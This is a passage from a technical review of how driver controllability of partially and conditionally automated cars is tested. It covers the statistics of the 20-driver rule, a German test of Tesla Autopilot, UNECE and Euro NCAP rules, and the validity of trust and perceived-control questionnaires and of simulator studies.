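| True share of drivers who cope | Chance that all 20 cope |
|---|---|
| 85% | 4% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A design that 95% of drivers can handle fails almost two times in three. Larger tests are even harder to pass. If 99% of drivers can cope, a 29-driver test still has a 25% chance of at least one failure. In the 299-driver test for class C1, a design that only just belongs in the class passes 5% of the time. A design would have an 80% chance of passing only if about 99.93% of drivers could handle it. Engineers who have criticised the rule add that a carmaker would have to repeat the test for each new version of the system, unless it could show that the old result still applies.

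People may also be tempted to repeat a test that good designs often fail. If 90% of drivers can cope, the chance of passing is 12% with one attempt, but the chance of at least one pass in five attempts is 48%. Retesting after a real improvement is legitimate, but retesting after a trivial change and reporting only the pass makes the 95% confidence meaningless.

One remedy is to test more people and allow one failure. With 30 drivers and at most one failure, a design that 85% of drivers can control still passes less than 5% of the time. The chance of passing rises from 36% to 55% for a design at 95%, and from 82% to 96% for one at 99%. Recording how close each driver came to a crash would also help, because it is more reassuring if all 20 drivers stop with four seconds to spare than with half a second. But turning those margins into a crash probability requires an assumption about the slowest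 drivers, and a test of 20 people provides little evidence about them.

None of this arithmetic corrects for an unrepresentative sample. If a carmaker recruits its own engineers, the 85% applies only to people like them. It also applies only to the situation tested. Another speed, a wet road or a lorry in the next lane could give a different percentage.

### Falling back on experts

Because no affordable test can separate C1 from C2, engineers commonly use expert judgement to choose the class. The guidance by Cao and colleagues for Level 3 and Level 4 cars explicitly permits this. Experts assess a prototype during design, and the carmaker may then sign off controllability based on a "customer clinic" (a test with ordinary users), an expert assessment or both. The guidance's checklist includes whether drivers can perceive the car's signals soon enough to react, whether they understand the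 system's limits, and whether their behaviour changes over time. The guidance sets no pass mark, and a carmaker may answer "no" to a question if it documents the reason.

Experts can consider hundreds of situations in the time it takes to stage one with drivers, and they can compare a new design with older ones that drivers have used for years. They are good at spotting that a warning is too quiet or a steering force too strong. But they are poor judges of how an unsuspecting driver will behave, because they know in advance that they are assessing a failure. Few people would have guessed from a design review that drivers would look straight at an obstacle and wait. Even trained observers sometimes disagree widely about how dangerous the same recorded takeover was.

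### A German test of Tesla Autopilot

Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute tried to turn the 20-driver rule into a practical test of partial automation (Level 2). Wiggerich's *Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments* describes the experiment, which used a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with software from 2021.

The institute recruited 39 people aged 19 to 68 through newspapers and social media. None had used adaptive cruise control or automatic steering before. The institute told them they would be judging the comfort of a new car. Twenty drove with Autopilot, after reading the manual's instructions to keep their hands on the wheel, pay attention and intervene at once if the system reached a limit. The other 19 drove the same car manually.

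Each participant followed another car around a 1.6 km test track for 14 laps, about half an hour, at up to 60 km/h. Then an experimenter took a crash target out of a tent beside the track and placed it in the middle of the lane. Because of a bend, participants could see it at least 10 seconds before they would reach it. The car ahead drove straight at the target and swerved into the left lane when it was about 15 m, or one second, away. Neither Autopilot nor the Tesla's emergency braking could prevent a collision from that position, though a late collision warning sounded if the driver had not reacted. The participant had to brake or move into the free left lane.

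The swerve left drivers little time to react. If the participant was following at 20 m, the target was about 40 m away, allowing for the length of the car ahead. A driver who started braking after 1 second would need to decelerate at 6 m/s², and one who took 1.5 seconds would need more than 9 m/s², close to the limit of the tyres. Drivers who had already slowed down or moved over had a much easier task.

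Wiggerich set three criteria, and a car that missed any of them would fail:

- every driver avoids a collision
- the group's average minimum time to collision is above 1 second
- an experimenter in the passenger seat rates every driver's reaction below 7 on an 11-point scale of danger

| Result | Autopilot (20 drivers) | Manual (19 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 3 | 0 |
| Average minimum time to collision | 1.26 s | 3.79 s |
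| Drivers with a minimum below 1 s | 50% | 0% |
| Reactions rated critical or dangerous | 20% | 0% |

Autopilot failed on collisions and danger ratings. It passed on the average minimum time to collision, but only because one cautious driver had a minimum of 6.3 seconds. Without that driver, the average would have been about 1.0 second, right at the threshold. In an average, one driver's wide margin can offset several near misses. Wiggerich doubts that an average is a sensible criterion and suggests using the median or the lowest quarter of drivers.

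The manual group, which Volvo's experiments lacked, is the most valuable part of the design. All 19 manual drivers coped, and none came within a second of the target. The same calculation used for 20 drivers supports the conclusion that at least 85% of manual drivers would cope.

The collisions are weaker evidence than they look. Wiggerich reports that the difference between 3 of 20 and 0 of 19 was not statistically significant (*p* = .079). Even that figure overstates the evidence, because it comes from a chi-squared test, which is unreliable with so few collisions. Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers, gives *p* = .23. If three collisions had fallen on the 39 drivers at random, all three would have been in the Autopilot group about one time in eight. The difference in time to collision, however, is far too large to attribute to chance (*p* < .001).

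Its cause is less certain. Wiggerich attributes it to a lack of driver engagement. Most Autopilot drivers kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road but waited for the car to solve the problem or warn them, much as Volvo's drivers had. Manual drivers often slowed down as soon as they saw the target, and some changed lane before the car ahead did. But the two groups also followed at different distances. The experimenters had set Autopilot to its closest following distance, and nobody changed it, while manual drivers chose their own gap. A larger gap gives a driver more time to react, engaged or not. Wiggerich also notes that opening the gap was harder with Autopilot, because the driver had to press a button several times or touch the brake and lose the assistance.

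A carmaker or an authority testing whether people can handle the car doesn't need to separate these causes, because owners will face all of them together. But anyone who wants to fix the car needs to know how much each one contributed. If the short gap was the main cause, a longer minimum following distance might help more than another attention warning.

The test did not show that Autopilot was controllable in this situation, but failing the 20-driver rule does not prove that it was uncontrollable either. Seventeen successes out of 20 is exactly 85%, and the result is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 62% to 97%. The test also cannot rank Autopilot against its competitors, because the institute tested no other Level 2 system, and it did not measure how often Autopilot's owners meet a hidden obstacle. It does show that a driver test with fixed criteria is feasible, and that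 manual drivers can pass in a situation where half of a Level 2 group comes within a second of a crash.

### What the rules require

None of the main European rules for these systems requires carmakers to run a test like the German one. Most of the rules come from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Many countries inside and outside Europe apply its vehicle regulations. A carmaker submits a vehicle type to a national authority, which must approve it before it can be sold.

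At Level 3, UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, which the UK Government's *Safe Use of Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS)* describes as the first approved system designed to drive instead of the driver, under certain conditions. Mercedes introduced Level 3 systems in Europe in 2022 and BMW followed in 2023, according to MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025). The car must check that the driver is available and issue a takeover request, called a transition demand, when the driver needs to take back control. If the driver does not respond, the car begins to bring itself to a stop, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. The regulation therefore relies on ample time and an automatic stop, and does not require proof that a given share of drivers will respond.

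At Level 2, there is no such fallback for an obstacle that the car has missed, so controllability matters more. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) defines controllability as the probability that people escape harm once something dangerous has happened. The car's actions must remain controllable, including when it fails or reaches a limit, and the carmaker must allow for the driver's reaction time. But the regulation does not tie that probability to a number of drivers. The carmaker documents how it designed the car to be controllable, and the authority audits the documents. If the car cannot detect one of its own limits, the carmaker must justify why this is safe. The authority also checks some critical scenarios, such as one with an object that is hard to detect.

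The percentage in Regulation 171 applies to the car's performance. If a carmaker declares that the car can avoid a certain collision by itself, it must have evidence that the car does so in at least 90% of tests. The authority then runs the basic test twice, plus a third time if one run fails, and the car must succeed twice to pass. If runs were independent, a car that avoided the collision only 70% of the time would pass about 78% of the time. The track test is therefore a spot check, and the main evidence comes from the carmaker.

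Regulation 171 also requires the car to monitor its driver. The car must warn a driver who looks away for 5 seconds, and intensify the warning within another 3 seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car must eventually stop. UNECE acknowledges in the introduction that such monitoring is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". The Autopilot drivers who watched the target and waited would not have triggered an eyes-off-road warning.

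Later amendments allow the car to do more. The first set permits manoeuvres started by the system and lets it skip some reminders to hold the wheel, according to *UN R171* (2024), an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. In January 2026 a UN working party adopted a draft of a second set. Under the draft, the car may overtake without the driver's confirmation, hands-off on motorways and hands-on elsewhere, including in towns, according to the European Transport Safety Council's critical response, *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). Norway welcomed the improved driver monitoring but worried that the other changes brought driver assistance too close to automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

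Driver studies do influence these rules while officials are writing them. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 171* lists among its meeting papers studies of controllability and driver reactions by the European Commission's research centre, presented in July 2025. A GlobalAutoRegs entry from May 2024 lists another, from a Japanese laboratory, on unexpected malfunctions during hands-off driving. Studies like these can support a general limit, such as how long a driver may look away, but they cannot show that drivers will cope with a particular car that goes on sale later.

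Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Under a United Nations notice (2026), countries have six months to object to the draft (provisional number 185), so it cannot take effect before late January 2027. The regulation requires the manufacturer to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. A parallel proposal for a global technical regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), combines a safety case with computer simulation, track tests, road tests and monitoring after launch. A driver study could form part of the safety case for a car that can hand control back to a person, but controllability cannot be tested this way in a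 driverless taxi, because it has no driver.

**Consumer ratings.** Euro NCAP, which awards Europe's crash-test stars, grades Level 2 systems separately. Its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2025), in use since January 2026, gives a car up to 100 points for how much it assists and up to 100 for how well it keeps the driver engaged. Only the lower score counts. A car with 90 for assistance and 60 for engagement gets 60, and adding more assistance alone would not raise that score. Emergency functions can add up to 100 points, and a total of 160 out of 200 earns the top grade.

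The principle is sound, but the engagement score measures features of the car and its documentation. A system gets 10 points if its name contains "assist" and none if it contains "auto" or "pilot". Reliable detection of hands on the wheel is worth 5. Cars also earn points for a clear handbook, a green symbol for assisted mode, a camera that detects phone use, and steering that the driver can easily override, which the laboratory measures by turning the wheel in a set pattern. Wiggerich objected to the 2020 version of the scheme because nobody had analysed how such features affect what drivers do. The new protocol checks driver monitoring much more thoroughly, but the objection still applies to the score as a whole.

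| Rule | Applies to | Main evidence about the driver's role | Test with a sample of ordinary drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Level 3 lane keeping | Takeover request, driver-availability checks, automatic stop | Not required |
| UN Regulation 171 | Level 2 | Audit of design documents, track and road tests, reports after sale | Not required; carmakers may offer one as evidence |
| Draft UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving | Manufacturer's safety case | Possible part of the safety case |
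| Euro NCAP, from 2026 | Level 2 | Points for design features, laboratory checks | Not required |

This may change. The Dutch infrastructure ministry is considering whether to add human factors to the approval of new vehicles, and so raised the question that van der Ploeg and colleagues studied. Wiggerich judged the German procedure practical enough for both approval and consumer tests.

Software updates would make either plan harder. Tough, Grover and Avery report in *Safety Grading Scheme for Highway Assisted Driving Technology* that one carmaker improved its Euro NCAP grade from "Moderate" to "Good" by sending new steering software to its cars. A laboratory can repeat a steering measurement in an afternoon, but a driver test would need 20 new people who do not know what will happen. The result might well be different too, because drivers tend to supervise a car less closely when it steers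 better.

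## Questionnaires: perceived control, trust and workload

Many driver studies collect drivers' opinions of the car, because what people believe about a car influences whether they switch the automation on, how closely they watch it and when they step in. Wiggerich's verdict on Autopilot did not take such opinions into account.

### What perceived control means

Perceived control is how far a person feels able to influence what the vehicle does, as reported in a questionnaire or interview. George and colleagues studied drivers who shared the steering with an automation that kept heading for a motorcyclist. After each trip, drivers rated their agreement with one statement, "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle", from 1 to 10. They also rated a matching statement after driving manually, as a baseline.

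Several related notions are easy to confuse with perceived control:

| Notion | What it describes | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived control | How far this driver feels able to influence the car | The driver's answers |
| Actual control | Whether this driver's input would change the outcome in time | The car's design and the physics of the event |
| Controllability | The share of drivers who can avoid harm in a given event | A test with many drivers |
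| Sense of agency | The experience of having caused an action | Answers about that action |
| Perceived safety | How safe the driver feels | The driver's answers |
| Trust | Willingness to depend on the car | Answers, sometimes behaviour |
| Desire for control | How much a person generally wants to control events | A personality questionnaire |

A train passenger can feel safe and trust the driver while having no control over the train, so feeling safe and trusting the driver don't imply perceived control. Agency differs from perceived control because it is the feeling of having caused something that has already happened. When a car brakes by itself, the driver may not feel that they caused the braking but still feel able to override it.

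Automation does not always reduce the sense of agency. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes a simulator experiment in which the car corrected the steering only when it was leaving the road. Drivers still reported less agency than in manual driving, probably because they could easily tell when the system had stepped in. In *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance*, 19 drivers rated their agency after each of 40 short trials, and help with slowing down did not significantly change their ratings. The results may differ because people notice a tug on the steering wheel more than a little extra braking, but neither experiment tested that explanation.

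Researchers disagree on how to define perceived safety and trust. *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* (Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, 2021) lists definitions of perceived safety that range from feeling relaxed to believing that one is secure from accidental harm. In what may be the most cited definition of trust, to trust someone is to accept that their actions could harm you, because you expect them to do something that matters to you. Some researchers treat trust as a cause of perceived safety, and others do the reverse. Nordhoff and colleagues treated perceived safety as the cause and found a strong link between the two in their survey of people who drive partially automated cars, but a survey that questions each person only once cannot show which one causes the other.

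### Feeling in control and being in control

A driver can feel fully in control just before a crash she cannot prevent. Suppose she is supervising a car at 30 m/s, with both hands on the wheel and a foot above the brake. The car in front swerves away and reveals a stopped vehicle 60 m ahead, with traffic in the lanes on both sides. If she starts braking after one second, she has 30 m left and needs to decelerate at 15 m/s², about 1.5 times what good tyres can provide. Most other drivers would crash too, so the controllability of the event is low, even though her perceived control was high.

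Another driver is in slow traffic at 10 m/s when his car fails to react to a stopped van 50 m ahead. He has never overridden the automation and feels like a passenger. If he pressed the brake after two seconds, he would have 30 m left and need to brake at only 1.7 m/s², which is gentler than an ordinary stop at a traffic light. His perceived control is low even though his actual control is high, and most drivers would cope. The low rating still matters, because someone who thinks the brake pedal does nothing may not press it.

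Ratings collected before these events would rank the two drivers in the wrong order. The order might be correct if the drivers gave their ratings afterwards, but only because they would already know the outcome.

George and colleagues found a hint of the same mismatch in real data. Slower reactions to the failures went with higher ratings of control (a coefficient of 0.24, *p* = .01), after allowing for the steering design and the other measurements. They had predicted the opposite. A driver who feels in control may see no need to hurry, or one who reacts late and still avoids hitting the motorcyclist may come away feeling capable.

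The result could also be due to chance. The team tested 15 predicted links between measurements and ratings. If none of the links were real and the tests were independent, there would be about a 14% chance of at least one result this strong. All 24 participants were aged 23 to 36 and came from one university's community. George and colleagues present their results as preliminary evidence for a method of evaluation. Still, the finding is enough to show that researchers cannot assume a high rating means a fast response.

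### The main scales

A single statement is quick to answer, which matters when people must do so after every trip. For most other concepts, researchers use longer, existing scales. Jian and colleagues published the best-known trust scale in 2000. They collected words that people associate with trust, then used further studies to turn them into statements such as "The system has integrity".

| Scale | What it covers | Form |
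|---|---|---|
| Jian trust scale | Trust and distrust of an automated system | 12 statements, rated 1 to 7 |
| Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving | Trust in the situation just experienced | Statements about that situation |
| NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) | Workload | Six ratings, usually from 0 to 100 |
| Van der Laan scale | Acceptance, divided into usefulness and satisfaction | Nine pairs of opposites, such as "useful" and "useless" |
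| System Usability Scale | How easy a system is to use and learn | Ten statements, converted to a score out of 100 |

The situational scale exists because a driver may trust a car on an empty motorway but not in roadworks, and one general rating would not show the difference. Holthausen (2020), in *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)*, first tested the scale with videos. People gave different scores after watching automation nearly fail than after watching it work. A second study, in a driving simulator, also gave evidence that situational trust is distinct from general trust in automation.

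The six NASA-TLX ratings cover mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, the person's own performance, effort and frustration. In the original method, people also compare these factors in pairs and choose which one in each pair contributed more to their workload. The researcher uses these choices to weight the ratings. Many researchers skip this step and take a plain average.

Different kinds of strain can produce the same average. Suppose a bored driver rates frustration at 70, effort at 20, mental demand and performance at 10 each, and the other two at 5 each. A busy driver rates mental demand at 40, effort at 35, time pressure at 25, performance at 10, and the other two at 5 each. Both averages are 20, although the first driver may be close to falling asleep and the second has plenty to do. For automated driving, the six separate ratings are more useful than their average.

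A low workload score is not always a good sign either, because the driver may be paying less attention to the road. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation*, drivers with high trust reported less mental load and effort than drivers with low trust, but they spent more time watching videos unrelated to driving and looked less often at the areas that matter for driving. A carmaker that aimed only for low workload scores might therefore make drivers less attentive.

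### Reliability and validity

A scale is reliable if it measures something consistently, whatever that something is. Researchers usually check whether people answer its items in a consistent way, using a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r* between them, its standardised form is

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Alpha values above 0.7 usually count as acceptable. If the average correlation between items is only 0.3, three items give an alpha of 0.56, while twelve give 0.84. A long questionnaire can therefore look reliable even if its items have little in common. Alpha can't be calculated for a single statement, so researchers can check its reliability only in other ways, such as by asking participants to rate it again.

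A scale is valid if it measures what it is named for. Researchers can check whether the items make sense to respondents, whether scores correlate with scores on related scales but not unrelated ones, and whether scores match some outside standard.

In *Self-report measures for the assessment of human–machine interfaces in automated driving*, Forster, Hergeth and colleagues (2019) applied these checks to nine questionnaires. They had 57 BMW employees drive a simulated Level 3 car twice, for about 15 minutes each time. One drive used a display that followed design guidelines, and the other used a version the team had deliberately made worse by shrinking the symbols, leaving out nearly all the text and removing the colours that indicated urgency. Participants filled in all nine questionnaires after each drive, giving 334 answers per person in total.

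Of the 34 subscales, 7 had an alpha below 0.7 with at least one of the displays. The worst had two items about whether other people would want the driver to use the system, and its alpha was 0.19 for one display and −0.13 for the other. A negative value means that people who agreed with one item tended, if anything, to disagree with the other. Nobody could yet buy a Level 3 car, so participants had to guess what their friends would think of one.

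Jian's scale was reliable, with alphas of about 0.94 for trust and 0.73 to 0.83 for distrust. But 17 of the 57 people struggled with the statement "The system has integrity", and 20 struggled with a statement on another trust scale that the system "uses appropriate methods to reach decisions". Most people will still rate that second statement, although drivers have no way to judge the methods inside a car's computer.

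The team then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying influences that could explain why some scores rise and fall together. They found three, corresponding roughly to how the display looked, how easy it was to use and whether people intended to use the system. Scores on Jian's trust questionnaire did not fit well with any of the three. They may reflect a fourth influence, or trust may be the wrong thing to ask about when evaluating a display. The grouping is uncertain because the study had only 57 people and 34 subscales, and Forster and colleagues cite advice to use as many as 300 people.

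The better display scored better on all nine questionnaires, which is reassuring for anyone who wants to use them to compare displays. The average usability score, for example, was 82 out of 100 for the good display and 67 for the spoiled one. Average trust was 5.63 out of 7 with the good display and 5.03 with the spoiled one, although the same automation was driving. This difference is a reason for caution in using trust scores to judge safety. People can reasonably trust a car less if they cannot tell what it is doing, but a carmaker could also raise trust by improving the display on a car that drives badly.

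### One general opinion

de Winter and Nordhoff (2022), in *Acceptance of conditionally automated cars*, doubt that people's answers separate trust, perceived safety, enjoyment and usefulness as clearly as the names of the scales do. They analysed a survey of 18,590 people in 17 countries, who read a description of a Level 3 car and then rated 41 statements. Some statements were about safety ("I would feel safe using a conditionally automated car"), and others were about fun, usefulness or the opinions of friends.

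A single factor explained 55% of the variation in the answers, and no other explained more than 4%. If every pair of statements were equally correlated, a first factor this large would imply a correlation of about 0.53. Someone who expects the car to be fun will therefore probably also expect it to be safe and easy to use.

De Winter and Nordhoff could also divide the answers into six sensible groups, but the correlations between the group scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.82. The highest was between the group covering safety and trust and the group covering enjoyment and similar expectations. These correlations are compatible with the three factors that Forster and colleagues found, because their method required the factors to be uncorrelated and so could not reveal a general opinion that influenced all three.

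Careless answering inflates the general factor but is unlikely to account for all of it. People who rush through a questionnaire and agree with everything produce high correlations between all the items. To check for this, de Winter and Nordhoff compared people who finished in under 10 minutes with people who took more than 20. The factor explained 60% of the variation among the fast group and 49% among the slow group.

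A second reservation is that the researchers left out four statements because they did not correlate strongly with the rest. These were about constantly monitoring the car, its general safety, accidents caused by malfunctions, and taking over after doing something else. De Winter and Nordhoff suspect that people answered them differently because agreeing meant disliking the car. That may be right, but people might also like the idea of the car and still worry about these things. These four statements are also the closest to the subject of takeover studies. The respondents had never driven such a car, and experience might give them more distinct opinions.

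Drivers who rate one design higher for perceived control may simply like it better. To show that the design affected perceived control in particular, a researcher needs evidence that it changed the answers about control more than the answers about fun or appearance.

### People who like to be in control

*Acceptance of automated vehicles* (Weigl, Nees and colleagues, 2022) reports work by two research groups, one in Germany and one in the United States, that independently tested whether people with a stronger desire for control like self-driving cars less. They measured desire for control with a 20-item scale from 1979, which includes the statement "I enjoy having control over my own destiny", and compared the scores with answers about self-driving cars.

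The correlation between desire for control and acceptance was 0.13 among 114 people in Germany and −0.07 among 601 in the United States. Neither differed significantly from zero. A shorter version of the German acceptance scale gave a significant correlation of 0.21, but unexpectedly, people who wanted more control were slightly more accepting.

Unreliable scales can hide a real link, because random noise in the answers weakens any correlation. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two alphas gives an estimate of what it would be without the noise. This correction does little to support the expected negative link between the trait and acceptance, since the German figure rises only to about 0.17 and the American one changes to about −0.08. The American study was also large enough to make a strong negative link unlikely. Even the most negative value in its 95% confidence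 interval, −0.16, would mean that the trait accounted for less than 3% of the variation in acceptance.

In interviews, people say they would refuse a self-driving car because they want control. They may mean control over driving, whereas the items on the 1979 scale are mostly about life in general. Someone who likes to lead at work may be glad to let the car drive in a traffic jam. A carmaker therefore cannot use a general desire for control to predict who will accept its system, and researchers studying perceived control need to ask about control of the car.

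### Whether answers match behaviour

Trust ratings are somewhat related to what drivers do. *Do you trust me?* cites earlier research in which drivers with higher trust took longer to take over or failed to act. In *Under pressure*, a simulator study of ransomware and a screen failure, drivers who did not resume control after a failure had higher situational trust than those who did, both for the silent failure (36 drivers analysed) and the explicit one (38). Drivers may have left the car driving because they trusted it, or they may have reported trusting it because they had left it driving and nothing terrible had happened.

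Behaviour is not a perfect measure of trust either. *Do you trust me?* found that drivers rarely intervened when the car made a sudden evasive manoeuvre. The study had no trust questionnaire and treated their inaction as a sign of trust. But drivers may also do nothing because they are startled or don't understand what is happening.

The Volvo obstacle tests give the most direct comparison between trust and crashes. Ljung Aust (2020), of Volvo Cars, compared the trust ratings, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"), of the 21 drivers who crashed with those of the 55 who did not. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, every driver who crashed reported high trust.

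Such a rating would be a more useful warning if fewer of the 55 drivers who did not crash trusted the car as much. If 40 of them did, 61 drivers had high trust and 21 of those, or 34%, crashed, which is little more than the 28% for the whole sample. If only 10 did, the figure would be 68%. The drivers also filled in the questionnaire after the event, so their answers do not show how well a rating given beforehand would have predicted the crashes.

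Trust changes quickly with experience, so it matters when researchers measure it. In an earlier pair of simulator experiments, researchers repeatedly paused an automated drive to ask participants about their trust on a 7-point scale. In the first experiment, with 31 people, average trust dropped from about 5.5 to 5.3 after a takeover request and then returned to 5.5. Half of the participants later experienced an unexpected malfunction, in which the car pulled over and stopped safely. Their trust fell from 5.7 to 5.1, but returned to 5.7 after the car overtook again without trouble. Trust fell again after another takeover request near the end and had not recovered when the drive finished.

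In the second experiment, some people learned beforehand why the malfunction might happen and practised the safe stop. Their trust did not fall significantly when the malfunction occurred. The groups compared had only about a dozen people each, so the experiment could easily have missed a small drop.

The quick recovery in ratings is good for a carmaker that wants people to keep using its system, but it suggests that drivers may not judge the car accurately. A car that malfunctions once in a drive of 23 miles is very unreliable, and a few minutes of normal driving afterwards are no evidence that it has improved. The safe stop gave drivers some reason for confidence, but their ratings seem to have depended heavily on what the car had done most recently.

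Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, measured both trust and behaviour in a simulated Level 3 car. In a high-risk drive, drivers reported less trust, watched the road more and took over more often than in an earlier low-risk drive. When the automation failed, trust fell at once and recovered gradually, while monitoring rose when the failure began and dropped as soon as it ended. The trust ratings alone might have led a researcher to assume that drivers were still watching more carefully after the failure ended.

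### Meaningful human control

Some researchers study meaningful human control, which is broader than whether the driver feels in control. It is an idea from philosophy about how people can remain responsible for machines that act partly on their own. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for it in 2018. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people involved, such as a driver's wish to change lanes smoothly or society's wish that cars obey traffic law. The tracing condition requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one human who can be responsible for it.

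Touching the steering wheel is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control in this sense. The responsible person may be an engineer or a regulator instead of the driver. It is hard to justify blaming a supervising driver who had no realistic chance of preventing a crash, even if that driver is legally responsible.

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, examined how the tracking condition relates to feelings of safety and trust. They used interviews with 99 drivers of Tesla's FSD Beta, a forerunner of FSD Supervised, some of whom also discussed the simpler Autopilot. A program searched the transcripts for places where a driver mentioned a task such as braking and, within the next 20 words, something about safety or trust. The researchers then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted. These are the totals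 for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane:

| What the driver reported | Car did what the driver wanted | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe | 41 | 13 |
| Feeling unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusting the car | 22 | 2 |
| Lacking trust | 1 | 9 |

The 13 exceptions in the first row are the most informative. In some, drivers felt safe because they were confident they could step in. One said, "I keep my foot almost always on the gas pedal", ready to override sudden braking. This driver felt safe because of perceived control, which does not show that the car braked well. Other drivers assumed that the car's decisions were better than their own. One said the car had chosen a lane that looked slower but turned out to be faster.

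The 37 unsafe cases are weaker evidence of a link than they look, because drivers who explain why a manoeuvre felt unsafe will nearly always describe something they did not want. The two judgements are therefore hardly independent. The people interviewed were also early users who had joined a test programme, and there was no record of the car's movements to check their accounts against.

The newer simulator study by George and colleagues addresses part of this problem by comparing ratings with measurements. The more a driver and the automation pushed the steering wheel in opposite directions, the less the driver felt that the car "understood my intentions" (a coefficient of −0.34, *p* = .001). After the experiment, drivers also wrote that resistance to their steering reduced their sense of control, while gentle guidance in the direction they wanted had a positive effect. A car can measure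 steering conflict continuously, so engineers could use it to find places where drivers and the automation steer against each other.

But these ratings cover only the driver's side of meaningful human control. George and colleagues did not ask, for instance, whether the makers had clearly defined where the system should operate. How responsible a driver feels also does not settle who ought to be responsible. If a carmaker designs a system that people cannot supervise, blaming the driver is unfair even if the driver accepts the blame.

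### What questionnaires can contribute to safety

Drivers' opinions matter for safety because they affect how people use a car. Engineers distinguish disuse, leaving a helpful system switched off, from misuse, relying on it in situations it cannot handle. Both can start with a mistaken belief that a simulator would not reveal. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker, in *I use it too liberally*, link misuse of partial automation to trust that does not match what the system can do.

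Even regular users have reservations about partial automation. In the 2021 survey by Nordhoff and colleagues, 41% of those who answered agreed that they were sometimes unwilling to hand over control to their partially automated car. The survey also found that 1% of respondents reported sleeping while the car was in partially automated mode, which people are unlikely to do with an experimenter on board. Even this small share matters, because these cars need a driver who is watching all the time. The true figure could be higher, since people may not admit to sleeping, or lower, since some may have answered as a joke.

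Questionnaires are less useful for detecting confusion about who is driving. In the same survey, 89% agreed that they always knew when their car was in partially automated mode, but drivers who were wrong about the mode without realizing it could also have agreed. Endsley's freeze method suits this better, because the researcher can check drivers' answers about who is steering and who must brake against the car's actual state.

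A high rating from drivers is not evidence that a car is safe. Nordhoff and colleagues found an average rating of 4.2 out of 5 for feeling safe, but this does not correspond to any crash rate or any share of drivers who would avoid harm. Drivers could give such a rating because the car is good or because they are complacent. The respondents had also chosen to take part, and many came from Tesla owners' groups or worked for Toyota.

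Treating ratings as a target is also risky, because a carmaker can raise perceived control without making drivers better able to intervene. A reassuring display and steering that is easier to override can both raise drivers' scores, but only the steering change would help them avoid a crash.

Trust is even harder to use as a target, because the right amount depends on the car. A trust rating of 6 out of 7 may be reasonable for a car that brakes for every stopped vehicle but dangerous for one that misses some of them. To find out whether trust is justified, researchers need to ask drivers what they expect the car to do in particular situations, then test the car in those situations. If most drivers expect it to brake for a stopped vehicle in its lane and it does not, the carmaker has found a hazard, even if those drivers rate their control highly.

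## Whether behaviour in a study carries over to the road

Researchers learn more from watching what drivers do than from asking how they feel. But these drivers are in a simulator, on a test track or in a specially fitted car, and they usually know they are being studied. The results apply to a car on sale only if its owners would behave in much the same way.

### Relative and absolute validity

A test has relative validity if it ranks conditions in the same order as real driving does, and absolute validity if it also gives the same values. Suppose drivers in a simulator brake 2.4 seconds after an old takeover request and 2.0 seconds after a new one, while drivers on the road take 1.9 and 1.6 seconds. The simulator has relative validity because the new request is faster in both settings. It lacks absolute validity because its times are too long and it overstates the benefit of the new request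 (0.4 seconds instead of 0.3). A carmaker choosing between the two requests needs only the ranking. But if a rule required drivers to brake within 2 seconds on average, the old request would fail in the simulator even though it passes on the road.

According to Pipkorn, simulators have correctly shown the direction of a difference, such as whether drivers slow down. They have not reproduced the values measured on real roads, and sometimes not the size of the difference either. Simulators are therefore accurate enough for many comparisons of designs, but not for a controllability test.

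Even a comparison of two designs can mislead if the study removes the condition in which they perform differently. For example, if a new warning helps only drivers who have stopped paying attention, alert volunteers will respond equally fast with and without it, and the researcher may conclude that it is useless.

### No real danger

People in a simulator know that a crash will not hurt them. They may therefore respond less urgently than they would on the road, or take risks they would avoid there, so the bias could be in either direction.

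The evidence suggests that drivers take longer to resume control in a simulator than on the road during routine takeovers. In 2017 Eriksson and colleagues compared 26 people in a simulator with 12 who drove a Tesla on Autopilot on a public motorway. The motorway drivers generally resumed control faster. Times from the two settings were strongly correlated, which the team took as a sign of relative validity. But the groups consisted of different people in different cars, and no driver faced a hazard, so the comparison doesn't show whether the findings apply to emergencies. Wang and Zhou, citing 2024 work by Himmels and colleagues, add that simulated automation also behaves differently from real automation.

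In Pipkorn's second experiment, on a test track with a real car, people drove manually and also rode in a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle that they did not have to supervise. A takeover request sounded 5 to 6 seconds before the car ahead changed lane and revealed a work zone marked with cones. Everyone resumed control, nobody hit the cones, and people drove about as well as they did after driving manually. This seems to contradict simulator studies, which had often found worse driving after a period of automation.

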